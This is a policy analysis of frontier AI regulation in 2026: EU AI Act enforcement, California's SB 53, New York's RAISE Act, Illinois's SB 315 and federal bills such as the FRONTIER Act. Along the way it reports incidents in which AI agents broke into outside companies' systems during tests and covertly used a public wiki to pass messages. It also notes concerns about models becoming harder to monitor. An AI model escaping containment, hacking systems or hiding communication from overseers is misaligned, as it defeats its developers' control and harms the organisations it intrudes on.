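The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it has made an initial finding of a breach.

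Only a small staff is available to use these strong powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100, with higher pay and faster recruitment so that it could compete for staff with the companies it supervises.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and independent experts can carry out evaluations on its behalf. People who work with AI companies can also report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, which the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

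### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions were about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

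The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't sent requests to some companies with which it was already in close contact. OpenAI and Anthropic were talking to the Commission at the time about incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and some of Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. EU officials quoted in a news report on Euronext said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public.

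In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about another case, in which the company's agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the law requires reports without undue delay, and Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the case. Regnier also said the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case.

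The Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, and it had sent formal requests.

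By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission had announced no fines and does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any model developer. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, since its powers were only four months old. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

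In these incidents, the companies' agents broke out during testing, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to Constantin, lawyers say the law therefore doesn't cover testing before release. If they are right, the AI Office has limited power over some of developers' most dangerous work.

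There are also good arguments that the law applies before a model is released. Article 55 explicitly covers risks that come from developing a model, and the notification duty can begin while the model is still in training. It would be odd to require a company to report a model months before release if the law didn't apply to it until then. The Code also calls for its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to assess risks throughout development.

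The exemption looks strongest for an experimental model that a company never releases or uses to provide a service, and weakest for an agent running on a model already on sale. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how far the exemption reaches, and a case could take years to get to the court. Until then, a company that wanted to spend as little as possible could treat safety during internal testing as optional and accept the legal risk.

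The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November a group of organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued in a letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. They also urged the Commission to go beyond information requests and, where necessary, evaluate models, impose fines and remove models from the market.

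### The Digital Omnibus and the delay

While the EU was putting an enforcer in place for its general-purpose model rules, it also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems. These systems are either used in sensitive areas, such as screening job applicants, or serve as safety components in products already covered by EU safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

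The European Commission justified the changes by saying that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems with applying the Act. One of the main problems was a lack of technical standards, the documents that tell a company in detail how to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that difficulties with the standards helped cause the delay. Supporters could reasonably argue that it is unfair to penalise a company for failing to meet a requirement that nobody has yet spelled out. Digital rights groups objected that people would have to wait longer for protection from systems that can affect whether they get a job or a loan. They also feared that once the EU had weakened the Act under pressure from industry, companies would ask for further concessions.

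The delay shows that rules can be loosened, but the Omnibus also tightened some. It banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. It also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and clarified the Office's powers to inspect.

The model duties may have been easier to keep on schedule because the Code of Practice was ready about three weeks before they began. Companies could object to the Code, as Meta did, but they couldn't say they had no guidance on how to comply. If that explanation is right, a future safety mandate is more likely to start on time when detailed guidance comes out first.

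The delay puts companies that prepared early at a disadvantage. A developer of job-screening software that prepared for the original deadline of August 2026 was ready sixteen months before the law required it. The proposal to delay had been public for months, but the final text came into force only days before that deadline. Some of the preparation will still be useful in December 2027, but by then the developer will have paid for staff, testing and record-keeping, while a competitor that expected the delay and waited could spend the same money on its product.

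## What California, New York and Illinois require

No federal statute in the United States requires frontier developers to plan for severe risks, but three states have passed laws that do. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's most demanding duties start a year later. The three laws share most of their wording. Each requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is the kind of management-based regulation that Coglianese and Lazer describe.

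### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That threshold is ten times the EU's, so SB 53 would not cover the model in the European example above, which used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

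Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish a short description of it at release, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules, so a smaller company takes little legal risk by ignoring them.

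New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and differ from SB 53 mainly in their deadlines, penalties and means of checking compliance.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
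| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations of training | Same | Same |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
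| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

A company that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the shortest deadline. If it discovers a reportable incident on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by Thursday morning, and its report to California by 19 January.

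New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The statement names the developer's main owners and contacts, and the developer pays a share of the cost of administering the law. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the state doesn't assess the model before accepting the filing.

The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois both require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee who used it and quarterly summaries for directors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly describes these requirements as going further than California's SB 53. Both laws give special protection only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower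 statute to protect any employee who reports a breach in good faith. California's law is tougher on retaliation because once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### What the company decides for itself

All three laws address catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad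 legal advice.

A large developer's framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. In New York, the framework has to do so "in detail".

Each company decides what its framework says, including which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are enough. The framework must address the use of outside evaluators, but a company could probably meet that requirement by writing that it uses them when it sees a need. No provision stops a company from releasing a model it has assessed as dangerous, unless it has promised in its framework not to.

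EU law gives companies less discretion than the state laws do. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to mitigate systemic risks, and the Code of Practice expects a state-of-the-art framework. Under the state laws, a company only has to explain how it incorporates recognised standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This requirement may put some pressure on a company whose rivals do much more, but the company doesn't have to match them.

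When it releases a model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes the kind of information it removed. It also has to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company can set a different reasonable schedule itself, but in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it.

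New York's requirements may grow, because the law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting and publication duties. Those powers seem to be about information, though, and using them to set a minimum standard of safety would be a stretch.

### How a published framework becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will test the safeguards of any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Before 2026, skipping the test would have broken a promise, but now California's attorney general can sue the company for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so rivals and customers can complain but can't sue under SB 53.

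The attorney general can also sue a company over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well the company follows its framework. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It favours starting with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology, and says that this approach holds developers to their safety commitments. The description fits the California and New York statutes, but Illinois goes beyond transparency by requiring audits. The laws hold developers to their commitments only to a degree, because a company can change its framework at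 any time. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and nobody has to approve either. Under the wording of SB 53, a company could apparently drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model the next day and publish the change as late as 31 March. This could well be legal if the company misled nobody in the meantime, though it might bring bad publicity.

Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce, as the first alleged breach of SB 53 showed. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model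 from, for example, acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it had relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project thought this was inadequate because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

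If the case had gone to court, a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by a sentence in its own plan, which gives other companies a reason to write theirs vaguely. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI appears to have faced no penalty over this release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company has to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it.

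### What an Illinois auditor can check

From 1 January 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor once a year. A company that qualifies as a large developer later gets 90 days to comply. The auditor must determine whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the law that contains the framework duties, for example by checking whether it ran the tests it promised in its framework and whether its published summaries match the results. The auditor also describes any material deviation, recommends how to comply better, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have real authority.

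The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The law doesn't expressly let the auditor run tests on a model. An auditor who reads the records of a test can confirm that it took place, but may not be able to tell whether a better test would have found something.

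The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company that promised very little and kept its promises should pass. The audit does cover the ban on misleading statements, because the ban is in the same section as the framework duties. An auditor who saw internal results that contradicted a company's public assurances about catastrophic risk would have to treat that as a possible breach. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't directly cover them.

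The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the company can hire a different auditor the following year, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business some reason to be lenient. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor can't fine the company or stop it from releasing a model, but the report could give the attorney general evidence that would otherwise be hard to get. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own law only if the federal law requires comparable audits.

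The audit gives a company a reason to spend early, mostly on good records. An auditor will want to see which tests the company ran, when it ran them, and who approved the release. Long-run alignment research would help with the audit only if the company had promised it in its framework.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. The bill also required annual independent audits, incident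 reports within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers.

Its penalties would also have been much larger. For a violation that led to serious harm, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum for a first violation would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

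Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would have applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. Critics also worried that the threshold would go out of date, eventually catching routine models and missing smaller ones that had become dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

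Newsom asked three experts, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, to prepare advice on what to do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani et al.), was published in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing, and that governments collect reports of harm from models in use. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who evaluate models, and thresholds that lawmakers could update. Its main principles did not include a general duty of care or a ban on dangerous releases.

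Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations the following month, announcing the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The law follows the advice on publication, whistleblowers and incident reports fairly closely, but does less about verification. Companies must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any, and the law gives evaluators no special protection.

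SB 53 omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, audits and ban on dangerous releases. Its opening findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings aren't binding. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. SB 53 still selects models by training computation, an approach Newsom had criticised, but a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

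Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon brought its own law closer to it. Its legislature had passed a stricter RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers before signing the act that December, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes removed the ban on risky deployment. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute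 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits the audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

Illinois then brought audits back with hardly any opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Daily Herald reported, and only five state senators and no member of the House voted against it. The new cost is likely to be modest for a developer that already follows its own safety framework, which helps explain the companies' support. An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a company follows the framework it wrote, and the findings in California's SB 53 acknowledge that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. For the same reason, these laws do little to make a company with a good framework invest more.

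### The first investigation and lawsuit

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company during a test. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 didn't cover the attack. Wiener called the omission a mistake.

The reason is probably how the law defines a critical safety incident. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nothing suggests that the break-ins came close to that. A company also has to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one has been hurt. But the deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it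 and materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time, so the company could have argued that neither condition was met. New York and Illinois copied the same definition, and their shorter deadlines won't help if a similar incident isn't reportable.

An incident can still show that a developer broke its own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in that framework how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight, and to do what they describe. If OpenAI's framework promised containment or monitoring that the company didn't provide, California's attorney general could sue, whether or not OpenAI had to report the break-ins.

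Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He said that month that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

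In mid-November he sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. They could rest on other state laws, which SB 53 leaves in force. If they rest on SB 53, misleading the public about catastrophic risk would fit one of its prohibitions, but testing a model without enough safeguards would violate it only if OpenAI's own framework had promised more.

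California doesn't appear to have won any penalties under SB 53 as of early December 2026. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well companies have met their reporting duties, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of these reports in January 2027.

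## Whether the United States will adopt a federal requirement

Members of Congress proposed several bills and drafts in 2026 that would impose safety duties on frontier developers, but by early December neither chamber had passed any of them. The proposals differ widely in how much safety work they would require and how they would affect state law. Congress is therefore considerably more likely to pass some kind of federal law than one that requires extensive safety work.

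### Two forecasts that failed

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government and share the results of their red-teaming. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

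Two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws failed in 2025. House Republicans first put a ten-year moratorium on these laws into a budget bill, a type of bill the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. But a president can't repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. The administration still wants Congress to override state AI laws. CSIS describes the administration's stated goal as a federal framework that can preempt the "state patchwork".

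The administration's view of the risks changed in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced the Mythos model and its hacking abilities. Before that, Trump officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and dealt with the issue mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

### The June order and the Great American AI Act

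In early June, Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It established voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws stay in force.

About three days later, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main duties would fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would have to publish a safety framework covering much the same topics as the state laws. They would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, and state attorneys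 general could enforce the federal standards.

In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call points out that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

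House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because federal law would limit what states can require instead of setting a minimum. Even Bullock, who thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, judged that as written it was worse than no law, because it would preempt so many state laws.

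### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a shorter bill on 23 July. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the draft's approach to frontier models and narrows its preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), duties would rise with the size of the company:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risk assessments by the time of release, and would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
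- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also register, write and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, an outside body licensed by the government, to assess its safety continuously.

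The spending test matters for a company that spends heavily before it earns much. A developer with $100 million of annual revenue and $3 billion of spending would escape the main duties of all three state laws, but the FRONTIER Act would treat it as large.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive the reports. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who opted in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

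The bill goes further than the state laws in two other ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, gives the under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those minimums could stop a company from complying by promising very little. But the under secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would decide how strict they are, so an administration that disliked the law could set them low. The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI's break-ins that summer, which SB 53 didn't cover, would probably have been reportable.

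The verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster costing $1 trillion has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were greater than that. The most capable models have the largest expected benefits, so the standard would tolerate the most risk from the models that could do the most damage. The bill also leaves much of the detail, including when corrective action becomes compulsory, to later rules.

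The bill's strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The bill also protects developers by barring other federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds.

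The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would leave in place general laws, rules on how businesses use AI, and laws protecting children. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing laws too, since the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute it targets.

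Critics of the June draft mostly considered the FRONTIER Act an improvement. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. But the bill dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, calls these the best part of the draft. It notes that under the new bill an employee could report an incident to the government through a confidential channel but would have no federal protection against being fired for it.

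The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by early September.

### The Senate talks

The most ambitious federal proposal of 2026 was never published. Three senators negotiated it: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms that Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override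 state AI laws.

The senators' proposal would have revived much of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, this time with a Republican committee chair in the negotiations. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models.

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, with concerns from Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*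 (2026), that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

That same day Cruz blocked a separate bill that would have provided access to new models 45 days before their release. The bill would have burdened companies with delay more than expense. A developer that handed over a finished model on 1 March could not have released it until mid-April, but it could have shortened the delay by giving access while still running its own tests.

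Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that the company itself would control. Unanimous consent saves time by skipping the usual debate, but a single objection defeats it. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a model would also have to meet the bill's safety criteria before the company could sell it across state lines.

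### The November proposals

House members announced two more proposals on 19 November, after the elections. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to come, according to Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, then released a draft of the text on 2 December.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency. The federal government would oversee these requirements, impose civil penalties for violations, and have emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so unlike under the FRONTIER Act, companies would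 also have to meet any stricter state rules. Maloy says she supports the bill because it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

### What most of the drafts share

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Senate talks | SAFE AI Act (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, with federal minimums | Not reported | Yes |
| Incident reports | Framework must cover the response to incidents | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
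| Outside check | Audits twice a year | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Testing with government experts, if Klobuchar prevailed | Outside reviewers |
| Duty of care | No | No | Yes | Not announced |
| Power to stop a model | No | In an emergency | Yes, before release | In an emergency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not reported | Civil penalties |
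| State laws | Blocks rules on developing models for three years | Blocks new frontier safety duties | Overrides them | Leaves them in place |

The duties most likely to become law are publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents and undergoing some kind of outside check. Nearly every draft includes them, and members of both parties have sponsored them. State experience supports this. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does had become law.

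This pattern is awkward for the early-payment argument. The federal duties most likely to pass are largely ones that big developers already have under state law, or will have by 2028. A company that complies with California's SB 53 and has prepared for an Illinois audit would have to do little more to comply with a federal version of the same rules. The provisions that could force it to invest substantially more, such as a duty of care or a government veto over releases, either were sticking points when the Senate talks broke down or appear in only some of the drafts.

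The emergency power may be an exception, because both of the later House proposals include it and a version of it came up in the Senate. But officials could use it only against an imminent catastrophe, so it would rarely affect a company's ordinary budget. It would mainly give developers a reason to keep evidence that their models are under control.

Whether private firms or the government should do the checking is still in dispute. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers licensed by the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent market for these services exists yet, so the government has to do the work at first and should hand it over only gradually. Like Illinois's auditors, private verifiers would also have a reason to please the companies that hire them. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by requiring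 verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A government tester would have to compete with AI companies for staff, as the EU AI Office does.

Safety groups also object to letting companies set their own standards. In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and no limit on stricter state laws. They called these demands a minimum. The July version of the FRONTIER Act failed to meet at least the last one.

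### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Every bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Sponsors can reuse the text and the compromises behind it, but they will have to reintroduce their bills and start the process again.

The majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills reach a vote. Cruz, who cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess and blocked the early-access bill, will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who had doubts about the talks, is next in line among the Democrats. In the House, Trahan will now be in the majority on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act. A bill that Democrats like should therefore advance more easily in the new Congress.

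A federal requirement would be hard to pass because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Democrats will need Republican support, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump revoked the one binding federal duty that existed and has since preferred voluntary arrangements, including the September accord with six companies. Republican senators may be reluctant to vote for a mandate he opposes. But his administration has taken the risks more seriously since April, so a veto isn't certain. He would probably want limits on state laws in exchange for signing.

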